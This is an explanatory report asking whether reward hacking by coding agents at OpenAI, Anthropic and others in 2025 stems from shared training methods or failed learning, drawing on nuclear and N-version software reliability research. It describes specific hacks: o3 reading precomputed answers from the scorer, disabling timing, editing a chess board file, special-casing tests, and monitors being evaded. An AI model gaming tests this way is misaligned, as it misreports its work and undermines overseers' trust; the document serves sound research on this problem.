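# Common causes versus failed learning in AI failures that appear at several developers

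## Two explanations when several developers have the same AI failure

In early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model that sometimes passed programming tests by rigging or sidestepping them instead of writing working code. METR, a research nonprofit that had tested models from both companies, judged in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that the behaviour was general, not specific to one model or developer.

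When the same failure turns up at several AI developers, there are two possible explanations. The later developer may have ignored an available lesson, or the developers may rely on the same methods, suppliers or data, so that each would have had the failure regardless of the others. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If companies are failing to learn from one another, they need better ways of passing on warnings and stronger reasons to act on them. If a shared method or supplier keeps producing the failure, they need to change it, because a warning won't help much while they keep using it.

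### How a coding agent learns from graded tasks

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit programs on a computer. Developers train it partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries tasks, a program scores the results, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how the Qwen Team, which builds the Chinese company Alibaba's models, makes such tasks. The team's software starts from a change that programmers made to a public code project to fix a reported problem. It separates the repair from the accompanying tests, then returns the project to its unrepaired state. A script runs the tests and gives a single result, pass or fail. Before a task is used, the script has to fail the broken project and pass the repaired one. The agent then receives a description of the problem and tries to solve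 it, and the script's final result is the reward. The computer system, the files and the scoring program together make up the *test environment*.

This is easy to do at scale, since software can both build and grade the tasks. But the script checks only the final state of the project, not how the agent got there. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring or the task setup instead of doing the task as intended. The Qwen Team lists shortcuts such as looking up the original repair on the internet, altering the tests or the scoring script, and writing code that does little more than pass the visible tests. METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast routine for a graphics chip, and o3 produced code that searched the running scoring program for the correct answer, which the program had already computed, and returned it. The code also disabled a step that the scorer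 needed to measure the running time.

A hack that passes the tests earns the same reward as a real fix, so training reinforces both. The Qwen Team measured how often attempts with different shortcuts passed in its own training data. Its agent passed about 60% of attempts overall and 72% of those in which it had retrieved some piece of the existing solution. It passed only 41% of those in which it tampered with the scoring script, in test environments that the team had already hardened. These are associations, and an agent may tamper mostly on tasks that are already going badly. Anthropic saw that pattern in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its model from early 2025, which typically wrote special cases for particular tests after several failed attempts at a general solution.

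Many recent models also write out a *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that comes before an answer or action. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, its published report on the models' training and testing, OpenAI (2025) explained that reinforcement learning shapes this text too, as the models learn to try different strategies and recognise mistakes. The chain of thought is useful to investigators because it sometimes states a plan to get round the tests in plain words. But Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning text often left out clues that had influenced its answers, so the record is incomplete.

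### Common cause, failed learning and two other possibilities

A *common cause* is one shared factor, such as a training method, supplier or dataset, that produces the same failure at several developers. For reward hacking, reinforcement learning on graded tasks is the obvious candidate. NIST, the US government's standards institute, described the sequence in late 2025: developers turned increasingly to this training for complex work such as software development, and began to run into reward hacking. NIST offered this as background and did not test it, but the mechanism is easy to follow. Any company that rewards a passing script will reward whatever makes the script pass, with no need for contact between companies. (Teams that work separately have made the same mistakes in ordinary software too, and engineers have built statistical models of such coincident failures.)

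*Failed learning* means that a developer has a failure even though a warning had reached it, a workable fix existed and there was time to apply it. A developer that knew about a problem but had no fix has not failed to learn, and neither has one that received the fix too late to use it.

Some repeated failures fit neither description well. An *unsolved problem* is a failure that developers know about but have no available fix for, so its repetition does not show failed learning. METR leaned towards this reading of reward hacking. It reasoned that cheating by a coding agent annoys customers and costs the developer money, so developers have some incentive to stop it, and its persistence at several of them suggests that it may not be easy to solve. The inference is sensible but not strong, since companies also leave fixable faults in place when the fix is expensive or slows a release.

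The Qwen Team's position shows how hard it can be to separate the two explanations. The team considers reward hacking inevitable when models are trained hard against an imperfect measure, and holds that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve. Yet it also reports that after it filtered out badly made tasks and monitored the agent's behaviour during each attempt, the share of tasks solved by hacking on three versions of a standard programming test fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share solved without hacking rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Particular forms of a problem can thus have good remedies while the general problem remains unsolved, so an *available fix* here means a remedy known at the time that would have prevented the failure or made it much rarer.

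The last possibility is a *copied failure*, which passes from one model to another, for example when a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a small test environment, built around a number puzzle, where test results can be compared with whether the answers are mathematically correct. When only about 1.2% of the examples a model first learned to imitate contained reward hacking, later reinforcement learning amplified the habit until test scores rose and true correctness collapsed. A developer that trained a model on examples from a rival's agent could pass on the habit without noticing.

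Cloud and colleagues also found that one model can pass a trait to another through data with no visible connection to the trait, such as strings of numbers, according to Nature Asia's summary of their 2026 paper in *Nature*. But the effect appeared only when both models were built from the same starting model or closely matched ones, and the traits tested were simple, such as a favourite animal. If a failure spreads between competitors that build their models from scratch, it is more likely to spread through examples that contain visible hacks.

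A failure can appear for one reason and persist for another. A training method used across the industry might produce reward hacking at two companies at about the same time, before either could have warned the other. If one then publishes a fix and the other is still releasing models with the fault a year later, the common cause explains why the fault appeared, and failed learning may explain why it persisted. Any finding of failed learning therefore has to specify a particular model and date.

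### Timing, knowledge and mitigation

The evidence that separates these explanations concerns when a warning arrived, what it contained and what a developer could have done with it.

The *warning date* is the day a failure at one developer became known to others, publicly or privately. An investigator compares it with the dates when a second developer trained and released its model. If the second model was finished by the warning date, its developer could not have used the lesson in training. If the model came much later, the developer had a chance to learn, though that alone does not prove that it missed anything. The relevant interval is the *time to act*, from the warning date to the last point when the second developer could have prevented its own failure.

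A failure is usually discovered before other developers are warned about it. METR tested early versions of o3 and o4-mini over 15 days and found that o3 attempted reward hacking in roughly 1% of its tasks. OpenAI published the finding in its system card on 16 April 2025. A competitor that relied on the card could not have known about the finding before that day, although METR and OpenAI did.

What the other developer knew depends on what it had been told, and in how much detail. Researchers have long understood, as NIST notes, that AI systems find loopholes in the tasks people set them. This general warning gives a developer reason to look for loopholes but no indication of where they are. The o3 card also contains a specific warning. In 5 of 24 runs of one task, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring, for instance by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded a tiny running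 time. An engineer at another company could read that and check the company's own scoring programs the same day. But fixing the one loophole that a specific warning describes may leave many others open.

Developers also share warnings privately. In March 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes how the exchange works. The pilot covers Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The information must concern exploitable flaws in models, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate them, or capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's examples of flaws include attacks that get round a model's safeguards but not reward hacking, although its definition also covers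 weaknesses that compromise a model's "intended functionality". Membership is therefore evidence that a channel existed, but only weak evidence that a given warning went through it. The Forum separates this exchange from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after a defined event. These reports normally go one way, so a government may hold a warning that competitors have never seen.

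Mitigation covers whether a fix existed, what drawbacks it had and whether the developer applied it. In Anthropic's account of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ordinary user testing missed the model's special-casing of tests, but automated classifiers detected it in the training transcripts, and Anthropic put partial mitigations in place before launch. It reported that these made the behaviour significantly less frequent in typical use. It suggested that customers who still had trouble instruct the model to produce general solutions and monitor for signs such as repeated editing and testing of a single file. Anthropic also wrote that it wanted to improve further while keeping the model strong at programming, which hints that a fix might weaken its programming.

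A fix can also appear to work better than it does. METR compares two ways to use a monitor that catches reward hacking during training. The developer can penalise the model for each detected hack, or it can repair the flaw in the scoring that the model exploited. METR considers repair more difficult but more robust, because penalties may teach a model to hack in ways that the monitor misses. If so, a developer could report fewer detected hacks, and other companies could adopt its method, without much reducing the hacking at any of them. Faulting a company for not using a fix therefore requires some evidence that the fix reduced the hacking itself and not just the number of hacks that the monitor caught.

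### The counterfactual test

These kinds of evidence are used together to judge whether acting on the warning would have prevented the second failure or made it much rarer. If it would have, and the warning had reached the developer, the case is one of failed learning. If it would not have, the failure has another explanation.

Which explanation is right depends heavily on the details of the case. In an invented example, Company A announces on 1 March that its coding agent has been rewriting tests, and explains how to stop it. Company B reads the announcement that day. On 1 June, B releases a model that also rewrites tests.

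If the fix takes 30 days, B could have started as late as 2 May and still finished by the release, so it had two months to spare. Acting on the warning would then have prevented the failure, so B failed to learn.

Now suppose the fix takes 120 days. Even if B had started work within the hour, it would have finished on 29 June, four weeks after the release. B could have postponed the release, and whether it should have depends on how much harm the fault does and what a month's delay costs. Faulting B for not postponing would be a criticism of its priorities, which is different from saying that it overlooked a lesson it could have used on schedule.

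In the last variant, the fix again takes 30 days, but it consists of repairing the scoring programs used in training, and B's training had ended in February. It was already too late for this fix when A first said anything, so the 92 days are irrelevant to it. B could retrain the model, at some expense, or there might be a second remedy that works on a finished model, such as a monitor that blocks edits to test files. If B could have installed one before June, failed learning is again a possible explanation. The deadline for acting depends on the fix, so an investigator has to identify the fix before counting the days.

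The judgement can also change with B's next model. If B trains a new model over the summer and releases it with the old fault on 1 December, 275 days after the warning, B would have had time for even the 120-day fix, provided the fix still worked on the newer model.

The counterfactual question for a common cause is whether B's failure would go away if the training method that A and B share were replaced and A's warning still went unread. In the 30-day case, the answer to both this question and the earlier one may well be yes, because the shared method produced the fault and B had the means to remove it but did not.

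### Which dates outsiders can find

Every date is known in the invented example, but real cases usually have gaps. Outsiders can usually find out when a developer released a model or a system card and when researchers posted a paper. They can seldom find out when a training run began or ended, when staff first noticed a failure, or who received an internal report about it.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, and the companies were especially secretive about training data and the computing power used in training. Two of the questions bear directly on repeated failures: how long the final training run took, and which other models the developer derived the model from. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from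 the same project, lists the training time for o3 and o4-mini as "Not disclosed". It lists the sources of model-generated training data the same way, and that entry is where evidence of a copied failure would be. Even a full answer on training time would not show when the run took place, because the question covers only duration. The index's sample answer is a run of 90 days, with no start or finish date.

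Developers occasionally reveal more. Anthropic stated in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April 2026, that a first early version had been available for internal use since 24 February. Anthropic's staff could therefore observe the model's failures for 42 days before most outsiders could read the card.

Gaps like this bias the count in both directions. Measuring from a public warning to a public release overstates the time to act when the fix could only be made during training, which ended at some earlier, unknown date, and so makes failed learning look more common than it is. Private warnings have the opposite effect, because a company that heard in January about a fault published in March had two more months than the public dates show. Errors of a few weeks hardly matter when a year or more separates the warning from the release, but when the interval is two or three months,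 it is often impossible to tell from public dates alone whether the second developer could have acted in time.

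## Why teams working separately make the same mistakes

Nuclear power plants have spare safety equipment, such as extra emergency generators, so that one can take over when another breaks. The spares don't help if the same fault stops all of them. Reliability engineers have therefore spent decades studying why separate machines fail together, and much of what they found also applies to AI companies that work separately.

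### Common-cause failures in nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps a database of these events. Analysts at the NRC count a set of failures as a common-cause failure if it meets four criteria:

- Two or more components fail, are degraded, or have defects that would make them fail when called on.
- They fail within a period short enough to put the plant's safety task in doubt.
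- A single shared cause is responsible, and it reaches them through a coupling mechanism.
- The failures lie within the components' defined boundaries.

The period usually matches the equipment's mission time, which is how long it must keep working in an accident, for example 24 hours. The failures do not have to be simultaneous. NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* explained in 2018 that poor maintenance can make several machines fail at around the same time but not at the same instant.

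A cause explains why a component fails, and a coupling factor explains why the same cause reaches several components. If a maintenance manual contains an error, the error is the cause, and the coupling factor is that one crew services every pump from that manual. Engineers can make a joint failure less likely by correcting the manual or by having different crews use different manuals. For coding agents, the cause might be a reward for passing a badly written test, and the coupling factor might be that all the developers use reinforcement learning or hire the same testing supplier.

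Failures with a common cause can look different. The NRC gives the example of two motor-operated valves at a plant with poor control over its procedures. One valve fails because its limit switch has the wrong setting. A correct setting on the other valve does not rule out a common-cause failure, because the same poor control could have led someone to install that valve's packing wrongly. Similarly, OpenAI's o3 tampered with a timer and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote special cases for particular tests, but this difference does not show that the failures had different causes.

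The NRC prefers broad descriptions of a cause, such as "inadequate test control", because plant operators have often tried to prove that a failure was isolated by pointing to small differences between parts. But someone could blame almost any AI failure on competitive pressure, which would not tell a developer what to change. A useful common cause has to be specific enough that a developer could remove it and see whether the failures stop.

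The time window carries over less well to AI. A plant needs one because its spare machines have to work during the same emergency. AI developers don't serve as backups for one another, and two models released a year apart can have the same fault for the same reason. The time between releases matters mainly because a longer gap gives the second developer more time to learn from the first.

### Twenty-seven programs written separately

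Software engineers once hoped to avoid joint failures by having programmers work separately. In *N-version programming*, several people or teams write the same program independently, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If each version fails independently on one input in a thousand, any two should fail together on only one in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from one specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss the project with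 each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

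Attending the same university does not explain the shared failures, because programs from different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one California program failed 936 times. By chance, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles, which causes errors when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of the problem might be harder than others, so many people would get them wrong. They also suggested that testing may catch one-off slips more easily than common misconceptions, which would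 leave the shared faults behind. This could matter for AI too, because outsiders mostly see the failures that a developer's own tests missed. If developers test in similar ways, those failures will be more alike than the ones the developers caught.

The failures coincided far more often than chance would predict. None of the students had been warned about another's bug, so a failure to learn from each other's bugs can't explain this.

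Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students criticized the result for years. They argued that the student programmers had worked too casually and tested too little, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a UCLA experiment with six programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

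Knight and Leveson replied around 1990, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that the number of identical faults was irrelevant. Two different bugs can make two programs fail on the same input, and Knight and Leveson could find no sign that anyone had tested the UCLA programs for such shared failures. They also pointed to a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which also found that failures were not independent. That experiment was their best answer, because its programmers had used a method close to the one the critics favoured, and one of the critics had taken part.

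Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments could not justify assuming that versions fail independently at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, a later paper by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, still called the correlation of faults a debatable topic. Lyu had been one of Knight and Leveson's original critics. Knight and Leveson never claimed that extra versions were useless. In their experiment, voting among three programs cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, though independent failures would have allowed a larger reduction.

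### Why hard inputs produce joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically how programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate. In their model, some inputs can be harder to handle than others. For each input *x*, θ(*x*) is the chance of failure for a program chosen at random from all those that a population of programmers might write.

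If two people write their programs separately, the chance that both programs fail on a given input is θ(*x*) multiplied by itself. Averaging over all the inputs gives E[θ²], where E stands for the average. Someone who knew only the average failure rate and assumed independence would instead square that average, which gives (E[θ])². The gap between the two is the variance of θ, a measure of how much the difficulty varies from one input to another:

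E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The variance in difficulty across inputs is never negative, so programs written this way fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. Their failures are independent only if every input that occurs in practice is equally hard.

In an invented case, 90% of the inputs are easy and 10% are hard.

| Inputs | Share of inputs | Chance that one program fails | Chance that two programs both fail |
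|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Hard | 10% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| All | 100% | 0.059 | 0.025 |

If the two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be the average failure rate squared, or 0.059² = 0.0035. They actually fail together about seven times as often, almost always on the hard inputs. If one program has failed, the chance that the other fails too is about 43%, because the input was probably a hard one. Adding a third program and taking a majority vote would hardly help, since the vote would still fail on about 5% of inputs, compared with 1% if the failures were independent.

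For reward hacking, the inputs are tasks, the programs are coding agents, and θ is the chance that a randomly chosen agent cheats on a given task. A task with a broken test, or with a scoring program that the agent can edit, might have a high θ for every developer's agent. Two companies' agents would then cheat on many of the same tasks even if the companies had never communicated. Such overlap is therefore weak evidence that one company copied from the other.

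In 1989 Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, and showed that such differences make joint failures less likely. Each method has its own θ, and the covariance replaces the variance in the formula. The covariance measures how far the inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. It can be negative, in which case the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If a different 10% of the inputs were hard for the second program's method in the invented case, both programs would fail on about 0.0011 of inputs, under a third of the independent figure.

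The large AI developers mostly use similar methods, so the original model fits them better than the extension does. This similarity makes a common cause likely, but it also means that a fix that works at one developer will probably work at another that trains its models in the same way. It is therefore harder to excuse a developer that ignores a published fix.

### Errors and weaknesses that language models share

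*Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) describes how language models have revived interest in N-version programming by making extra versions of a program inexpensive to write. The extra versions help less the more often different models make the same mistakes.

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions to measure how often more than 350 models made the same mistakes. On one dataset, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would agree only a third of the time.

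Two models' errors matched more often when the models came from the same developer or had the same base architecture, as expected if the errors had a common cause. Errors also matched more often when both models were accurate, even if the models came from different developers. More accurate models thus seem to be converging on the same remaining mistakes.

The measure excludes questions that either model answered correctly, so two models don't look similar just because both are good. But it treats all wrong answers as equivalent, even though some are more plausible than others. Capable models that have nothing in common could choose the same plausible wrong option, much as several students separately forgot the 180-degree case. Choosing a wrong option is also very different from tampering with a scoring program, so the 60% figure can't be used to estimate how often two agents would cheat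 on the same task. The figure is still a reason for developers to be careful about using a competitor's model to check their own, because the checker may make the same mistakes.

Methods for making models safe may have common weaknesses as well. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) checked seven alignment techniques (ways of getting an AI system to behave as people intend) against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. They were concerned with *defence in depth*, which means using several protections so that if one fails, another can still work. If ten protections each fail 10% of the time, independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail in the same conditions, all ten fail together 10% of the time, as often as a single protection would.

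Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train language models: learning from human ratings, learning from another AI's ratings, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. Dung and Mai judged that all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

- AI abilities advance very far or in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour.
- Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
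- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Good behaviour learned in training carries over badly to new situations.

The difficulty of judging work bears most directly on reward hacking.

The techniques with the fewest shared weaknesses also had large practical drawbacks. One is Scientist AI, a proposal for systems that explain and predict but do not act. Such systems would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Dung and Mai think private companies are unlikely to accept that loss of capability, for fear of falling behind. If they are right, competition will keep developers on similar methods, which will continue to produce similar failures.

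Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It rests on argument rather than measured failure rates, and it is not entirely consistent. In iterated amplification, a person breaks hard tasks into parts that weaker AI systems can solve. Their table lists this technique as safe from models that fake good behaviour early, but they warn in the text that systems trained this way may be prone to deception. The overlap among the three cheap techniques does not depend on this table entry, and it matters more to developers that rely on those techniques.

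### What a model can pass on through its outputs

A common cause acts on each developer separately, but a copied failure has to pass from one model to another, most obviously through training data. A developer might train a new model on a competitor's answers because they are cheap and good, and some of those answers may contain reward hacks. The *Countdown-Code* experiments suggest that even a small amount of reward hacking in the training data could do harm.

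Examples of hacks are visible, so a developer can search for them and remove them. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) tested a case where there is nothing obvious to remove. The researchers gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They then filtered the lists and trained a "student" model on them. The student became fonder of owls, although no list mentioned an animal.

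Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason why the effect needs two models that start with the same internal settings, or nearly the same ones. If the student starts with the same settings as the teacher did, a small training step on the teacher's outputs tends to pull it towards the teacher, whatever those outputs are about, while a student that starts with different settings has no such tendency. The hidden route is therefore most plausible between two companies that adapt the same openly released model.

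Timing helps to separate a copied failure from one with a common cause. A model can copy a failure from another model's outputs only if it was trained after those outputs became available. If it was, the next question is whether the failure would disappear if the developer left out the borrowed data but kept the training method. Outsiders can rarely test this because developers seldom disclose where their model-generated data came from.

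A copied failure can also involve failed learning. If the first developer had already warned that its agent tampered with tests, the second developer had reason to check the borrowed examples for tampering before training on them.

### Cheating before and after exposure

AI agents can also copy one another without any training, by reading each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. The experiments separate cheating that arises without contact between agents from cheating that follows contact.

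Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so only a program that cheated could pass every test. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An automatic check labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, so it accepted successful cheats and rejected honest solutions.

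In Vaid's experiments, agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of their members' submissions. In the first round, 33% of the agents cheated, even though the record was empty and none had seen another cheat. A follow-up experiment showed that one sentence in the teams' instructions accounted for the difference. It told agents that a submission would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and didn't get the sentence. This is a small example of a common cause, since the first-round agents had all received the same sentence and none had learned the cheat from another.

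Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This difference probably overstates the effect of exposure, because the cheats in these teams came from teammates working on the same problem. If one agent cheats because of something about the problem, the next agent is likely to cheat for the same reason, even without seeing the first cheat, just as a hard input in Eckhardt and Lee's model makes both programs more likely to fail.

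Another of Vaid's experiments largely avoids this difficulty by planting the cheats and varying only how many each agent saw. With gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model used for most of the work, 44% of agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat, and 96% did when it contained one. Seeing an accepted cheat therefore made agents much more likely to cheat, but many cheated without seeing one.

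Rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that a label of acceptance works as permission, while the code shows agents the method even when the cheat was rejected. Publishing a detailed warning about a reward hack might carry a similar risk if the warning later appears in text that agents read.

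Warnings from honest agents helped, especially early on. When the record carried no labels, a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. Once the record included labels marking the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

These results are about agents, so the 94% figure doesn't indicate how often companies copy one another's failures. Vaid's agents could open a file and find a rival solution that worked. A developer usually learns of a competitor's reward hack from a published report, with no sign that anyone approved of it. Developers also have staff who can decide to change a test or delay a release.

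Even among agents, the effect varied greatly between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. When agents running on three OpenAI models could see three accepted cheats, 68% to 100% of them cheated, depending on the model. The ranking may depend on the set-up, because Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and one kind of task, and cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied hacks far more often than an OpenAI model did.

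## Reward hacking appears in coding agents at several developers, early 2025

Between February and June 2025, outsiders learned from five disclosures that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic were cheating on tasks that involved writing code or working with files on a computer. The disclosures were only weeks apart, so their exact timing largely determines which company could have learned from the other.

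### Five disclosures from February to June

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, published the first, *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, in February. (Some researchers prefer the term *specification gaming* to *reward hacking* when the model is no longer in training.) Palisade told each model to win a game of chess against Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for it. The models had access to the computer that ran the game, and some stopped playing and edited the file that stored the board position.

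*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) gives the figures from Palisade's revised version of August 2025. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack in 36% of 123 runs. o3 hacked in 88% of its runs and never won a fair game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked without encouragement, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only when the prompt emphasized the opponent's strength. OpenAI released o3 in April, so the February version cannot have included its result, and it probably did not include Claude 3.7 Sonnet's either. All the figures come from a single task, and the judges disagreed about up to a quarter of the runs.

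Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February and reported in its system card that the model wrote special cases for particular tests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes that Anthropic attributed this behaviour at least partly to training that had rewarded special-casing.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, published on 14 March by Bowen Baker and eight colleagues at OpenAI, describes models that hacked during training, when a successful hack earns a reward. Rogero (2026) reproduces parts of those models' chains of thought in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One model wrote a plan to get round a verification function so that it would "always return true". Another, whose program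 kept timing out, wrote "Let's hack" after noting that the tests only called the main function and checked what it returned.

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, with a system card that summarised METR's findings. METR published its own, fuller account on 5 June.

### METR's tests of o3

METR ran o3 on two sets of tasks. HCAST covers a wide range of software work, and its scores have a fixed maximum. RE-Bench is a small set of hard AI research problems, such as writing a very fast routine for a graphics chip. o3 hacked in 0.7% of HCAST runs and about 30% of RE-Bench runs, and on one RE-Bench task it eventually hacked in every run. These figures come from an earlier version of o3, but METR saw similar results with the released version.

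METR suspected that the difference arose because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to try. But the RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and METR ran the agent on them with different software, so it could not isolate the cause. Whatever the cause, we can infer little about one company's reward hacking rate from another's unless both were measured on similar tasks.

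In one run, the scorer checked whether o3's answer was equal to the correct one. o3 submitted an object it had built to count as equal to anything, so the scorer recorded a correct answer, produced in almost no time, although o3 had not done the calculation.

METR looked for hacks in two ways. On RE-Bench, its staff read the runs with suspiciously high scores. They found hacking in three groups of tasks and then read every run in those groups. This revealed many more hacks, since a failed hack does not produce a high score. On HCAST, an honest solution can reach the maximum score, so a high score does not suggest hacking. METR instead had Claude 3.7 Sonnet flag suspicious transcripts, which people then checked.

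To compare the two methods, METR applied both to RE-Bench runs by Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both methods found the same two hacks, the monitor alone found two more, and the scores alone revealed one more. METR concluded that it may have significantly underestimated the amount of hacking. If the two methods miss hacks independently, these counts suggest about six hacks in total, one more than METR found. But the true number could be higher, because both methods would miss a subtle hack with an unremarkable score, much as two separately written programs can both fail on the same hard input.

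OpenAI could see more of o3's reasoning than METR could. In a pilot project, METR wrote a classifier to detect reasoning about reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it on a subset of 2,752 queries that METR had made to o3. OpenAI sent back the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 random ones from the rest. The chains of thought that METR read closely matched what o3 had described in its visible output. OpenAI therefore had a workable way to search its own records for hacks.

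o3 also seemed to recognise much of its cheating. After it had planned to take the precomputed answer to the graphics-chip problem, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered yes.

METR also tried asking o3 not to cheat. It took a RE-Bench task called Optimize LLM Foundry, added one of four instructions to the prompt, and ran each version 20 times. It counted the runs in which o3's first response described a plan to hack. Rogero reproduces the results as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

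| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to hack, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Use only methods that the task's designer likely intended | 19 |
| Do not cheat | 16 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 |
| The work will help researchers fight Alzheimer's, so take no shortcuts | 14 |

With only 20 runs per version, chance could easily produce differences of two or three runs. OpenAI's systems occasionally blocked a prompt as a violation of its usage policy, and METR reran those cases. If the systems blocked hacking runs more often than honest ones, the true hacking rates were higher than the measured rates.

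A general instruction therefore did not fix the problem for o3 on this task. More specific instructions worked better in later tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, who told models exactly which exploit to avoid. The rate of reward hacking fell for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was already low. But a user must know the exploit in advance to give such an instruction.

METR wrote that it had noticed similar behaviour in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and in OpenAI's o1. It did not measure how often either model hacked, and only had the impression that o3 hacked substantially more than earlier models. In June 2025, METR's view that the problem was general rested on examples from two companies. Later tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues supported that view. Every frontier model they tested, including models from Google and Elon Musk's xAI, exploited its instructions at least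 sometimes in most of their eight settings.

### The 51 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3

Anthropic published the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card 51 days before OpenAI released o3. If OpenAI first learned of the problem from that card, it had that long to act, and less time for any fix it had to make during training. METR finished 15 days of tests on an early version of o3 before the release, so that version must have been ready by 1 April, 36 days after the card.

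OpenAI had announced a version of o3, with test scores, on 20 December 2024, 66 days before the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card. OpenAI has not disclosed when it trained that version or how much more training it did before April, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 51 days it could have used.

Anthropic has not published its training dates either, but before launch its staff had already found the special-casing in their own model and partly fixed it.

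Both companies had more time to respond because there were earlier public warnings. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues date the first well-publicised cases in reasoning models to late 2024, and cite METR's September 2024 evaluation of o1-preview.

| Warning | Time before Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release | Time before o3's release |
|---|---|---|
| METR on o1-preview, September 2024 | About 5 months | About 7 months |
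| Palisade's chess experiment, February 2025 | Less than a month | About 2 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, 24 February | None | 51 days |
| Baker and colleagues, 14 March | Too late | 33 days |
| o3 card, 16 April | Too late | None |
| METR's report, 5 June | Too late | Too late |

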